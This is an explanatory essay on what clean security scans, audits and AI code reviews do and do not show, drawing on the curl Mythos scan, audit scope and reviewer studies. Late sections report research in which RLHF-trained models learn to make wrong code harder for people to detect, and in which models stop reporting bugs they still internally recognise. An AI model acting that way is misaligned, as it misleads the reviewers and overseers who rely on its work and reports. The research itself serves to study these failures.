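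One method is to calculate the range of values each variable could have. If the two inputs to the averaging function can be any signed 64-bit integers, their sum can be as large as 2^64 − 2, so the analyser warns of an overflow. If earlier code guarantees that both numbers lie between 0 and a billion, the sum is at most two billion, and the analyser has proved, without testing any inputs, that it cannot overflow.

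A sound analyser must sometimes warn about correct code, or leave a question open, because Rice's theorem rules out a perfect answer for every program. For example, the corrected binary search calculates low + (high − low) / 2 with 32-bit numbers. If the analyser has recorded only that low and high each lie between 0 and about 2.1 billion, it calculates that half their difference could be as much as 1.07 billion, and that adding low could bring the total to 3.2 billion. This is over the 2.1 billion limit, so it gives a warning. The result can't be larger than high, but to prove that, the analyser would have to track how low and high are related.

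The guarantee covers only certain kinds of error, typically overflows, division by zero and access to the wrong memory. An averaging function that always returned 0 would get no warnings, and neither would the invoice page that lacks an ownership check.

Many common security scanners instead search code for patterns that their rules describe, such as a call to a function known to be dangerous. If such a scanner gives no warnings, none of its rules matched, but the code may still contain a vulnerability that the rules don't describe.

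In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) checked how often that happened with two popular scanners, Bandit and Semgrep. They ran both on 4,152 Python programs that AI models had written for nine tasks, each chosen because it invites a particular type of vulnerability. The scanners flagged 515 programs from three of the tasks and none from the other six.

The two researchers then read 15 programs from each of those six tasks. Of the 90 programs, 24 (27%) were vulnerable.

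| Type of vulnerability | Vulnerable programs out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 14 |
| Weak cryptography | 7 |
| Predictable random numbers | 2 |
| SQL injection | 1 |
| Failure to check a website's certificate | 0 |
| Passwords written into the code | 0 |

In cross-site scripting, a website displays text from one user without making it safe first, so an attacker can run a script in another user's browser. Almost every program for that task had the flaw, and neither scanner detected it. Some of the other verdicts required judgement. The researchers first labelled the programs separately and disagreed on 15 of the 90, mostly about cryptography and cross-site scripting, before agreeing on an answer.

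Of the programs the scanners did not flag, 27% were vulnerable. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran call this the false-negative rate, but that rate is the share of vulnerable programs that go unflagged. The scanners flagged nothing on these six tasks, so their recall was zero. They gave no warnings about either passwords or cross-site scripting, which was correct in all 15 cases for passwords but in only one for cross-site scripting.

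Running Semgrep as well as Bandit didn't help, because Semgrep flagged no program that Bandit had missed. A team could have found the gap in a few minutes by running both scanners on a program with a planted cross-site scripting flaw.

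## What a security audit report certifies

A security audit can use every method described so far, from reading code to fuzzing and formal proof. Unlike a routine review, it starts with the auditor and the client agreeing on what to examine, and the report covers only that.

### What an audit fixes in advance

Suppose the online shop hires an auditor. The two sides first settle five things:

- the version of the code, usually by naming a commit (a saved state of the project)
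- the files in scope, such as the payment and account code
- the threat model, such as an attacker with an ordinary customer account
- the time, such as two people for two weeks
- the method, such as reading the code and running a fuzzer

Any of the five can keep the missing ownership check out of the report, and "no critical findings" would still be true. The auditor won't see the invoice page if a programmer added it after the agreed commit, or if it is in a folder outside the scope. If the threat model covers only attackers without an account, the flaw doesn't count, because visitors have to log in to reach the page. The auditor may also run out of time, or rely on a fuzzer that has no rule about who may see which invoice.

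AI audits have a scope too. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe a workflow that sets the components and kinds of vulnerability to look for before the search begins. For XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, they prompted a model with every pairing of a module and a kind of bug. One pairing exposed a function that should have reused a block of memory only if the block was large enough. The size check was reversed, although a comment just above it stated the rule correctly. The bug shipped in September 2023 and Apple fixed it in March 2026. Bajaj and colleagues call it trivial to spot for someone who reads those lines and knows what to look for, but a search that left out that module could have ended with a clean report.

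The threat model also determines what counts as a finding. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) advises people who scan open-source projects to give the scanner the project's latest threat model, so that they don't report issues the project considers out of scope. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg, who leads curl's development, describes a disagreement over what counts as a vulnerability. In May 2026 he received a report from a scan of curl's code with Anthropic's Mythos model. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", but curl's security team accepted only one. Three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team classed the other as an ordinary bug.

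In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. The team had also raised its threshold for calling an issue a vulnerability. The count for the same code can therefore be 45 or five, depending on who classifies the issues, and a team with a strict enough definition could truthfully report none.

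### From "no critical findings" to "secure"

Suppose the shop's auditor writes, "In ten working days, we found no critical vulnerabilities in the payment code at the agreed commit, assuming that staff accounts are trustworthy." The summary on the first page shortens this to "no critical vulnerabilities found". The shop describes itself on its website as "independently audited", and a salesperson tells a customer that the shop is secure.

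An audit's result can be overstated without anyone in this chain lying. The summary leaves out the time, the files, the version and the assumption about staff. The website leaves out the word "critical", so its readers can't tell that the auditor may have listed several serious problems one grade lower. The salesperson treats a limited search as showing that there are no vulnerabilities.

The rating "critical" can also mislead, because auditors usually grade each finding separately, while an attacker can combine several. Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks saw Mythos Preview chain low-severity bugs into high-severity attacks.

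A company may also announce that it has fixed everything the auditor found. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability. If an audit lists 14 vulnerabilities and each fix independently has a 7% chance of being incomplete, the chance that all 14 are complete is about 36%. The auditor therefore also needs to check the fixes and name the version that contains them.

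### What turned up in curl after a clean result

Apart from the five claimed vulnerabilities, the May report on curl was negative. It contained the line "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found" and described the search behind that result unusually well. The scan covered about 178,000 lines in two directories. Several AI agents read files in parallel, and the main session checked every candidate against the source code before recording it. The report also listed the areas covered, including all authentication mechanisms, HTTP/2 and connection reuse.

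The curl project received the report on 6 May. Curl's *CVE-2026-8925* (2026) records that on 14 May a researcher from AISLE reported a double free in the authentication code, a memory-safety error in which the program could release the same block of memory twice. The bug had been in curl since version 8.15.0, so it was in the code that Mythos had scanned.

The double free was one of 18 vulnerabilities that curl fixed on 24 June. Four were of medium severity and 14 were low. The table shows three of them in areas on the report's coverage list. The version numbers come from the advisory, curl's list of known flaws in version 8.20.0, and OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8932*.

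| Area listed as covered | Vulnerability fixed in June | First affected version |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Memory released twice | 8.15.0 |
| HTTP/2 | Memory used after its release | 7.88.0 |
| Connection reuse | Old connection reused after a change of private key | 7.7 |

Version 7.7 came out in March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). Years of fuzzing, several paid audits and scans by at least three AI security tools had therefore failed to find the connection flaw before Mythos also missed it.

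The Mythos scan had identified one of the 18 as a vulnerability, a recall of less than 6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because one person ran the scan once, while many researchers with different tools had several more weeks. AISLE, which found six of the 18, also sells a competing product. But a curl user who read "zero memory-safety vulnerabilities" in May would have been wrong to conclude that there were none.

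On 11 June, less than two weeks before the June release, Epoch AI more cautiously inferred from the scan that earlier AI tools seemed to have found all the vulnerabilities Mythos could have found in curl. Even that goes too far, because one scan can't show what the same model would find with different prompts or more runs.

The report attributed its clean result to curl's defences, such as size limits on its buffers and upper bounds on every number it reads. It said these prevent the kinds of bug normally found in that much code. A reader could have tested this explanation against the listed defences, which limit sizes, check numbers or control text formats but don't prevent a program from freeing the same memory twice.

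Curl's next release, 8.22.0, fixed nine more vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, then announced another 22 for October, including the first since 2023 that the project rated high severity. That brings the total to 49 in the five months after the Mythos report, compared with 188 in curl's entire earlier history. Programmers may have introduced some of the later ones after the scan, so the scan did not necessarily miss all 49.

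### Contracts that lost money after an audit

Failed audits are easier to see with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money according to fixed rules. Thefts from these contracts appear in a public ledger.

On 3 November 2025, an attacker took more than $100 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange whose contracts several security firms had audited. The contracts worked in whole units and sometimes rounded in the trader's favour. Rounding 1,000,000.9 down to 1,000,000 makes almost no difference, but rounding 8.9 down to 8 is an error of about 10%. The attacker first reduced the balances in a pool to a few units and then made many small trades, whose rounding errors lowered the pool's calculated value. An auditor who noticed only the rounding could reasonably have graded it as minor.

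One large theft doesn't show how often audits fail. Calculating that would also require counting the audited contracts that nobody has robbed, and some of those contain flaws that no attacker has found yet.

AI models can now attack many contracts of this kind. Epoch AI describes SCONE-Bench, an Anthropic benchmark of 405 Ethereum contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. A model receives a contract's code and has eight attempts to find and exploit a vulnerability. Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability in its test. This result doesn't measure recall in an audit, because a model that attempts a theft learns at once whether the money moved, while an auditor who finds nothing gets no such signal about whether they missed a vulnerability.

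The benchmark shows how an old audit loses value. A clean report from 2021 was evidence about what an expert could find in a few weeks at the time. An attacker in 2026 can search the same contract much more effectively. Its code is often still public and unchanged.

### Old bugs in the records of 2026

The public register of vulnerabilities shows a pattern similar to the curl and Balancer cases across much more software. Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 new entries from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

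Among high and critical vulnerabilities whose age when fixed is known, people reported those at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Each of those bugs was present through at least a decade of reviews, scans and audits. Any report from that period that found no vulnerabilities was wrong if its scope included the faulty code and that kind of bug.

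Developers review every change to the Linux kernel, and Google has fuzzed it continuously since 2016, but Bajaj and colleagues still found around 200 distinct crashes in it with the help of AI. One bug, which took one line to fix, had been there for more than four years. It appeared only if one part of the kernel changed a list of network devices while another part was sending data to them. Running either part alone gave a fuzzer no sign that it was getting closer to the bug.

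We can't use these records to estimate what share of old clean reports were wrong, because they include only bugs that someone has found and leave out reviews of code that was sound. The age figures are also incomplete, since Lbath and colleagues know the age of most bugs in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of other bugs. Most of the increase in old bugs reflects the overall increase in entries, though the share of old bugs among entries with a known age also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points.

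The records also don't show how much of the surge is due to AI. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 entries list an AI system as the finder, though most entries list no tool at all. Whatever the cause, people searched harder in 2026 and found serious bugs in code that had passed earlier searches. Ten years of use without a known vulnerability is therefore weaker evidence of security than it seemed in 2025.

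### Whether bugs run out

If a codebase has a limited number of vulnerabilities and people keep fixing them, clean audits should eventually become common and correct. Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether this happens. In 2005, Rescorla found no clear depletion of vulnerabilities in mature software. A year later, Ozment and Schechter did find a decline in OpenBSD, whose developers had audited its code for years. The decline was slow, since vulnerabilities present at the start of their study had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

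The decline that Ozment and Schechter measured in OpenBSD showed that people were finding less with the methods of the time, not that few bugs were left. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) recalls adding a feature to OpenBSD's networking code in November 1998 that contained a faulty comparison between signed integers. Anthropic announced in 2026 that Mythos Preview had found the flaw after 27 years.

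The dispute has returned with AI. According to Lbath and colleagues, some practitioners expect the surge of 2026 to end once AI has searched existing code. Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, is more doubtful in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, arguing that people tend to assume the rate of discovery will stay the same until a new tool overturns their estimate of how many vulnerabilities exist. Coverage-guided fuzzing overturned such estimates before AI did.

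Stenberg (2026) proposes measuring progress by the average age of newly found vulnerabilities. If tools had found nearly all the old ones, new reports would concern newly written code, and the average age would fall towards zero. In curl it had not begun to fall by April 2026, and two months later the project fixed the flaw from 2001. Lbath and colleagues also see no sign so far that vulnerabilities are running out in the code they could date.

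A simple model suggests that each side may be partly right. Suppose programmers add five vulnerabilities to a large project every month, and reviewers find and fix 10% of those present. The number present settles at 50, because 10% of 50 is five. In general, if programmers add a vulnerabilities a month and reviewers find a share d of the total, the number settles at

a / d

If a better tool doubles d to 20%, reviewers find ten vulnerabilities in the first month instead of five. The total then shrinks towards 25, and the monthly finds fall back to five. The surge ends, as the practitioners expect, but the project still has half as many vulnerabilities as it did at the start. A falling number of reports therefore doesn't show that a project is nearly free of vulnerabilities. The model's estimates are optimistic because it treats all vulnerabilities as equally easy to find and assumes fixes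 never introduce new ones.

Overlap between searchers is better evidence of how many vulnerabilities remain, as in capture-recapture. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities each year, which suggests that there are many to find. In October 2026, however, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. If such overlap became common, it could mean that current tools were nearing the limit of what they can find, or that everyone was using similar models.

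A clean audit by a stronger model can be weaker evidence than the model's benchmark recall suggests if the team has already fixed what an older model found. Suppose a project has 100 vulnerabilities, of which an older model finds 70 and a newer model would find 82, including the same 70. If the team has already fixed those 70, the newer model finds only 12 of the remaining 30, so its recall on this code is 40%, although its recall on a benchmark might be 82%. For a component with a 5% chance of still containing one of those vulnerabilities, a clean report from the newer model lowers the chance to about 3.1%, whereas a recall of 82% would imply 0.9%.

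When Mythos scanned curl, earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the remaining bugs were the ones those tools had missed.

### A negative report that others can check

Software suppliers already have a format, Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), for stating whether a particular publicly known vulnerability affects a particular product. A supplier that answers "not affected" has to give a reason, either in its own words or by choosing one of five standard justifications.

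| Justification for "not affected" | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| The product doesn't contain the component | The list of components |
| The component doesn't contain the vulnerable code | The version and build settings |
| The product never runs the vulnerable code | Which functions call it |
| An attacker can't control the vulnerable code | Where its input comes from |
| Existing protections stop the attack | Whether the attack fails in a test |

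The security tracker for Debian, a version of Linux, gives the same kind of reasons. Debian's *CVE-2026-8925* marks three Debian releases as unaffected by curl's double free, with the reason "Vulnerable code not present". Curl's advisory states that version 8.15.0 introduced the bug, and the newest of the three releases contains 8.14.1, so anyone can quickly confirm the claim. Debian's *CVE-2026-80231* gives as its reason that another flaw affects curl only on Windows and macOS.

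A clean audit is harder to justify because it also covers vulnerabilities that nobody has described yet. But an auditor can still attach a reason to each part of the result. For the online shop, a report might contain these entries:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version and scope | The exact commit; 212 files for payments, accounts and invoices; no outside libraries |
| Threat model | Attacker has a customer account; staff are trustworthy |
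| Attack classes tried | Missing ownership checks, SQL injection, cross-site scripting |
| Files read | 198 files, listed by name; 14 skipped |
| Tools and budget | Model, version and prompts; three runs per file; $400; ten hours of human checking |
| Logs | Full traces, with every rejected suspicion and the reason for rejecting it |
| Test of the reviewer | Found 16 of 20 planted bugs |
| Known gaps | Did not test two customers changing the same order at once |
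| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or the next change to the login code |

The rejected suspicions may be the most useful entries in the log. If the reviewer wrote that the invoice page is safe because another file checks who owns the order, a programmer can open that file and see whether it does.

A report is more informative when it lists attack classes separately for each part of the code. The module and bug class pairs that Bajaj and colleagues used would work well as a grid, with a mark for every pair the auditor tried. The entry "all auth mechanisms" in the curl report doesn't show whether anyone checked there for double frees, where the program releases the same memory twice. If nobody did, readers of a grid would have seen an empty box under "double free" in the authentication row.

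A team can sometimes replace a search for vulnerabilities with a rule that prevents them. Gaynor once helped a team whose application was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that the database treats as a command, at practically every query. Instead of reviewing each query, the team wrote a single function that handled queries safely, moved every query to it, and added an automatic check that rejects code that reaches the database any other way. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two. A reviewer can then report that every query goes through this function, rather than only that they found no SQL injection, and a machine can confirm this after each change. A formal proof can serve the same purpose for other properties.

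This works only when many vulnerabilities share a cause. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented just 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities curl confirmed in 2026 up to November.

The expiry date matters because the code changes and attackers get better tools. Curl 8.22.0 contained 525 commits made over 70 days, and the May report covers none of them. Lbath and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download match closed models' scores on security benchmarks about eight months later. When an auditor uses a model that few people have access to, a clean result is partly evidence that most attackers can't find a vulnerability yet. After eight months they may have an equally good model, so that seems a sensible upper limit on how long such a report stays valid. It may even be too long, since GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, came out four months after Mythos Preview and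 wrote working attacks almost as often in Anthropic's comparison.

### What a bug bounty adds

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. An audit ends on an agreed date, but a bounty can attract new people with new tools for as long as it runs. If nobody claims the reward, that is some evidence that the vulnerabilities it covers are hard to find.

The amount of evidence depends on how many people are looking, and people sometimes look without a reward. Curl ended its bounty at the start of 2026, after a year in which only about 5% of the reports it received were valid. But Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly email of 11 April that reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate. The team received seven that week and confirmed one.

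The number of vulnerability reports also depends on whether anyone is accepting them. In July 2026, curl's maintainers stopped accepting reports for the month to recover from the workload. A count of that month's reports would have made curl look as if it had no flaws, but the project fixed nine vulnerabilities in its next release and 22 in the one after.

The size of the reward matters too. If the shop offers $5,000 for a flaw that would let a thief steal $500,000, an unclaimed reward is evidence only about people honest enough to take the smaller sum. Apple offers up to $2 million for the most serious remote attacks on its devices, while Google paid Bajaj and colleagues $10,000 for a working attack based on their four-year-old Linux bug. Apple's reward gives researchers a reason to spend months searching, so it would be stronger evidence if it went unclaimed.

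Years without a claim also count for less if searching took a lot of work at the time. Lbath and colleagues found that people with no earlier credit in the register received 70% of the credits for vulnerabilities in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. A reward that went unclaimed in 2020, when a search might have taken an expert several weeks, is weak evidence of what a newcomer with an AI model could find now.

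## How people act on a clean AI review

A programmer can catch bugs that an AI reviewer missed, but will catch fewer if a clean report makes them read the code less carefully. Suppose the programmer catches half of all bugs and the AI catches 30%. If they miss bugs independently, 35% of bugs get past both. But if clean reports lead the programmer to skim the code and catch only 20% of bugs, then 56% get past both, compared with 50% if the team had never used the AI.

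Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Warnings about it in code review sometimes rely on evidence from other fields. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), for example, relies on a pathology study for its advice about time pressure. Some experiments have tested programmers directly, but in the main ones the AI supplied code or a list of problems, so they are only indirect evidence of how programmers respond to a clean report.

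### Less secure code and more confidence in it

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues randomly assigned 33 people to work with an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and 14 to work without it. Most of the 47 were students, and all could search the web. The table shows how many wrote a secure solution to each task.

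| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The second group is so small that each person in it accounts for about 7 percentage points. Across all five tasks, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure solution, after adjustment for experience and security training. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.28 to 1.02, just includes 1, which would mean no effect. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites another experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people who wrote C code with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than people without one.

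On every task, people with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. One task was to write a function that opened files only in /safedir. The assistant's code often checked only that the path began with "/safedir", so it would also have opened files in /safedir-old. People with insecure solutions to this task rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, while those with secure solutions rated it at 1.5.

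Current models write much better code than Codex did, so the error rates are out of date, but people may still be overconfident. The participants had code that ran and looked finished, and a clean review can give the same kind of reassurance.

### Where reviewers look after reading an AI's list

For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems, from poor documentation to logic bugs, in small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 professional developers. The developers did a third of the reviews without AI and another third starting from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers had compiled but presented as an AI's work.

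| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's reviews mostly commented on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on. They kept about 7.1 of its findings and added about 4.7 of their own, compared with 7.7 for developers without AI. Some of that difference is natural, because they didn't need to repeat problems GPT-4 had already reported. But its reviews contained only 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers found few of the rest.

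The longer reviews were not much more useful. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. GPT-4's additional findings averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems.

The differences in time and confidence were small enough to be due to chance. The AI changed where these developers looked, but unlike the people in Perry's experiment, they did not feel noticeably surer of their work. A team therefore can't rule out automation bias by asking reviewers how confident they are.

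The experiment is too small to show that GPT-4's reviews made no difference to people's odds of finding a planted problem. The estimated effect is almost exactly zero, but the data are consistent with anything from halving to doubling those odds. Tufano's team cites an earlier experiment with 85 participants, in which existing comments helped reviewers find specific types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Yang and colleagues, who built CRBugBench, cite a study of 4,335 pull requests in industry, in which developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer to close on average.

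One of GPT-4's reviews listed no issues in a Python stopwatch program that contained four planted ones. Only a handful of developers can have seen this clean report, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to one. A list of problems directs attention to certain lines, whereas an empty list might lead a person to search everywhere or not at all.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have finished their own. This would not save time, but it would keep a clean AI report from making them less careful as they review the code.

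### Approving more and commenting less

People may also relax as they get used to an AI's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests over seven months in 2025. They approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell between January and June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

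Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the increase in approvals and decrease in comments better than justified trust does. They argue that people with justified trust would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. However, the number of comments doesn't measure how closely people read the code. Better code would also have led to both changes, and the agents received updates during 2025.

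One result favours habituation over better agents as the explanation. A reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did, whereas better agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. But experience and time increase together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. Settling the question would require a direct measure of code quality, which the study doesn't have.

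### A critic trained on planted bugs

OpenAI tested how well people find faults in AI-written code with and without an AI's help. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and trained to criticise ChatGPT's answers.

Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly. Planting the bug made ranking easier because the contractor knew what a good critique should find. When contractors ranked critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with one another less, and critics trained only on those rankings performed worse.

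CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors working alone, even though the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, rather than planted ones, contractors preferred the models' critiques to people's in 63% of comparisons.

The researchers also tested teams, in which a contractor edited a critique written by CriticGPT. These teams were much more thorough than people alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT, but more than people alone. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. As in Tufano's experiment, people were better at judging what the AI had listed than at finding what it had missed.

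One of the paper's examples, which uses the same folder task as Perry and colleagues, shows why. ChatGPT's solution checked how the path began, and CriticGPT flagged that users could get around this with a similarly named folder. Anyone can test that claim by calling the function with the path of a file in /safedir-old. If CriticGPT had reported nothing, the contractor would have had no specific claim to test and would have needed to review the code from scratch.

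People can also miss problems in work they judge to be flawless. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated flawless answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

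### Rewarding code that draws no complaint

Developers also use such ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. If raters reward code when they notice no faults in it, a model can improve its score by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that are harder to notice.

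Let w be the share of programs that are wrong and m the chance that a rater misses the fault. If raters approve every correct program, the share they approve is

1 − w + w × m

Suppose 40% of a model's programs are wrong and raters miss 30% of the faults, so they approve 72% of the programs. Halving the number of wrong programs raises approval to 86%. Approval also reaches 86% if 40% of the programs are still wrong but raters miss 65% of the faults. The training process rewards both changes equally.

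Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed this effect with a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B. In a pilot study, people judging its programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

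The training barely changed how often the programs were correct, but the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points. They accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a student wrote, and they were more tangled and harder to read. A model rewarded for correctness instead misled people far less.

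The same incentive can affect an AI that reviews code. During training, a program can confirm that a reviewer has found a bug by running a counterexample, an input that makes the code fail. It usually can't confirm the verdict "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, paid small models b points for an unchecked "correct" and r points for a working counterexample. On a buggy program, "correct" always earns b. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, trying to expose the bug earns p × r on average. The simplest prediction is that the model will go on reporting bugs only if

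p × r > b

One of the two code models started with a p of 73.5%, so the reward for a working counterexample had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". When p × r was 5% below b, both models ended up reporting almost none of the bugs. When it was twice b, they kept reporting bugs. When it was three times b, they also called about half of all correct programs buggy. Each of these results comes from a single run per model.

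The same collapse also occurred in models trained on logic puzzles. A simple classifier could still largely separate the puzzles by their correct answer using a collapsed model's internal activity, so the model still represented the right answer even after it stopped reporting it.

These experiments show that the effect can happen in small models. Ten students are a small sample, and Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately left "correct" unchecked. The claim that training has made faults in current commercial models' code harder to notice still rests on an argument from incentives. Stricter automated checks, like those OpenAI uses when it trains models to write code, should weaken the incentive, but a model can still gain from faults the checks miss.

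### How often a person reviews the change

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the reviews of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for GitHub projects with at least 100 stars.

| Recorded reviewers | Share of pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| AI only | 22.7% |
| People and AI | 12.0% |
| People only | 3.9% |

People left a recorded review on only about 16% of these pull requests. In projects with pull requests from both people and agents, AI was the only reviewer on 35% of those written by people and 41% of those written by agents.

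These figures include changes that projects never merged. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45% of the agents' pull requests that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. If the 45% rate also held for the pull requests that Duma and colleagues counted, projects would have merged about one in ten of them on AI review alone. The comparison doesn't establish the study's conclusion that human involvement substantially improves outcomes, because maintainers may spend their own time on the changes they already want.

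Merging without any visible discussion is more common. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests by agents and found that 79% had no exchange of feedback and no edits by a reviewer. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the account that submitted the change also merged it in 78% of agents' merged pull requests and 58% of people's. Some of these submitters may have read the agent's code carefully before merging it, which the record would not show. All of these studies appeared before September 2026, when GitHub began to let Copilot's approval count as a teammate's.

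Some organisations require human approval. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Copilot Code Reviews* states that Copilot's comments are advisory and do not replace human review, security review or testing. Every pull request must still go through the existing approval process. The guidance has four steps for handling Copilot's comments, but none for when Copilot makes no comments. A sensible step for that case would be to review the code as if Copilot had not run.

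Such a rule helps only if the person who approves the change reads it. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect a sample when one person approves a long run of AI-written changes.

### The case for ending human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that mandatory human review of AI-written code only appears to provide assurance. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and changes often wait more than a day for one. As agents write more code, the queue grows and people approve changes they haven't properly read. Monperrus wants agents to review most changes. People would review changes an agent is uncertain about, high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable.

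The rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues measured is consistent with rubber-stamping. On CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 caught most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but a project that relied on it alone would have merged about a fifth of the bugs those reviewers had caught.

Other parts of the case are weaker. Monperrus cites high scores on SWE-bench, but about one in five of the leading agents' accepted patches later failed stronger tests. Monperrus also calls agents' reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but they can take 20 minutes and their findings can vary from run to run.

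Practitioners disagree about how full automation would affect quality and security, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). The study also describes a feedback loop in which people who review less become worse at reviewing, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* bases a similar warning about lost skills on one 1983 paper about industrial automation.

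Monperrus concedes that an AI reviewer may silently approve a change that a human would have admitted being unsure about. The main remedy is to run several independent agents and require them to agree before a change goes ahead. How well this works depends on what counts as agreement.

Suppose each of three agents finds 90% of easy bugs and 30% of hard ones, and half of all bugs are easy. Each agent also objects to 10% of correct changes, independently of the others. If 5% of changes contain a bug, three possible rules give these results:

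| Rule for approval | Bugs missed | Correct changes blocked | Risk of a bug after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single agent approves | 40% | 10% | 2.3% |
| At least two of three approve | 41% | 3% | 2.2% |
| All three approve | 17% | 27% | 1.2% |

A majority vote among three agents catches no more bugs than a single agent, because when one agent notices a hard bug, the other two usually outvote it. Requiring all three to approve cuts the misses by more than half, but not to the 6% that independent agents would miss, because agents tend to miss the same bugs. It also blocks more than a quarter of correct changes. If people have to resolve those, they will again have much of the review queue to work through.

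The description of a change can also bias an AI reviewer, and agents that read the same description may all be biased in the same direction.

Monperrus also wants agents to publish their test results and reasoning with each approval. That may be more useful than adding agents, because three reports of no problems still give a person nothing to check. If an agent includes a test that requests a file in /safedir-old and checks that the request is refused, a person can run the test and see what it covers.
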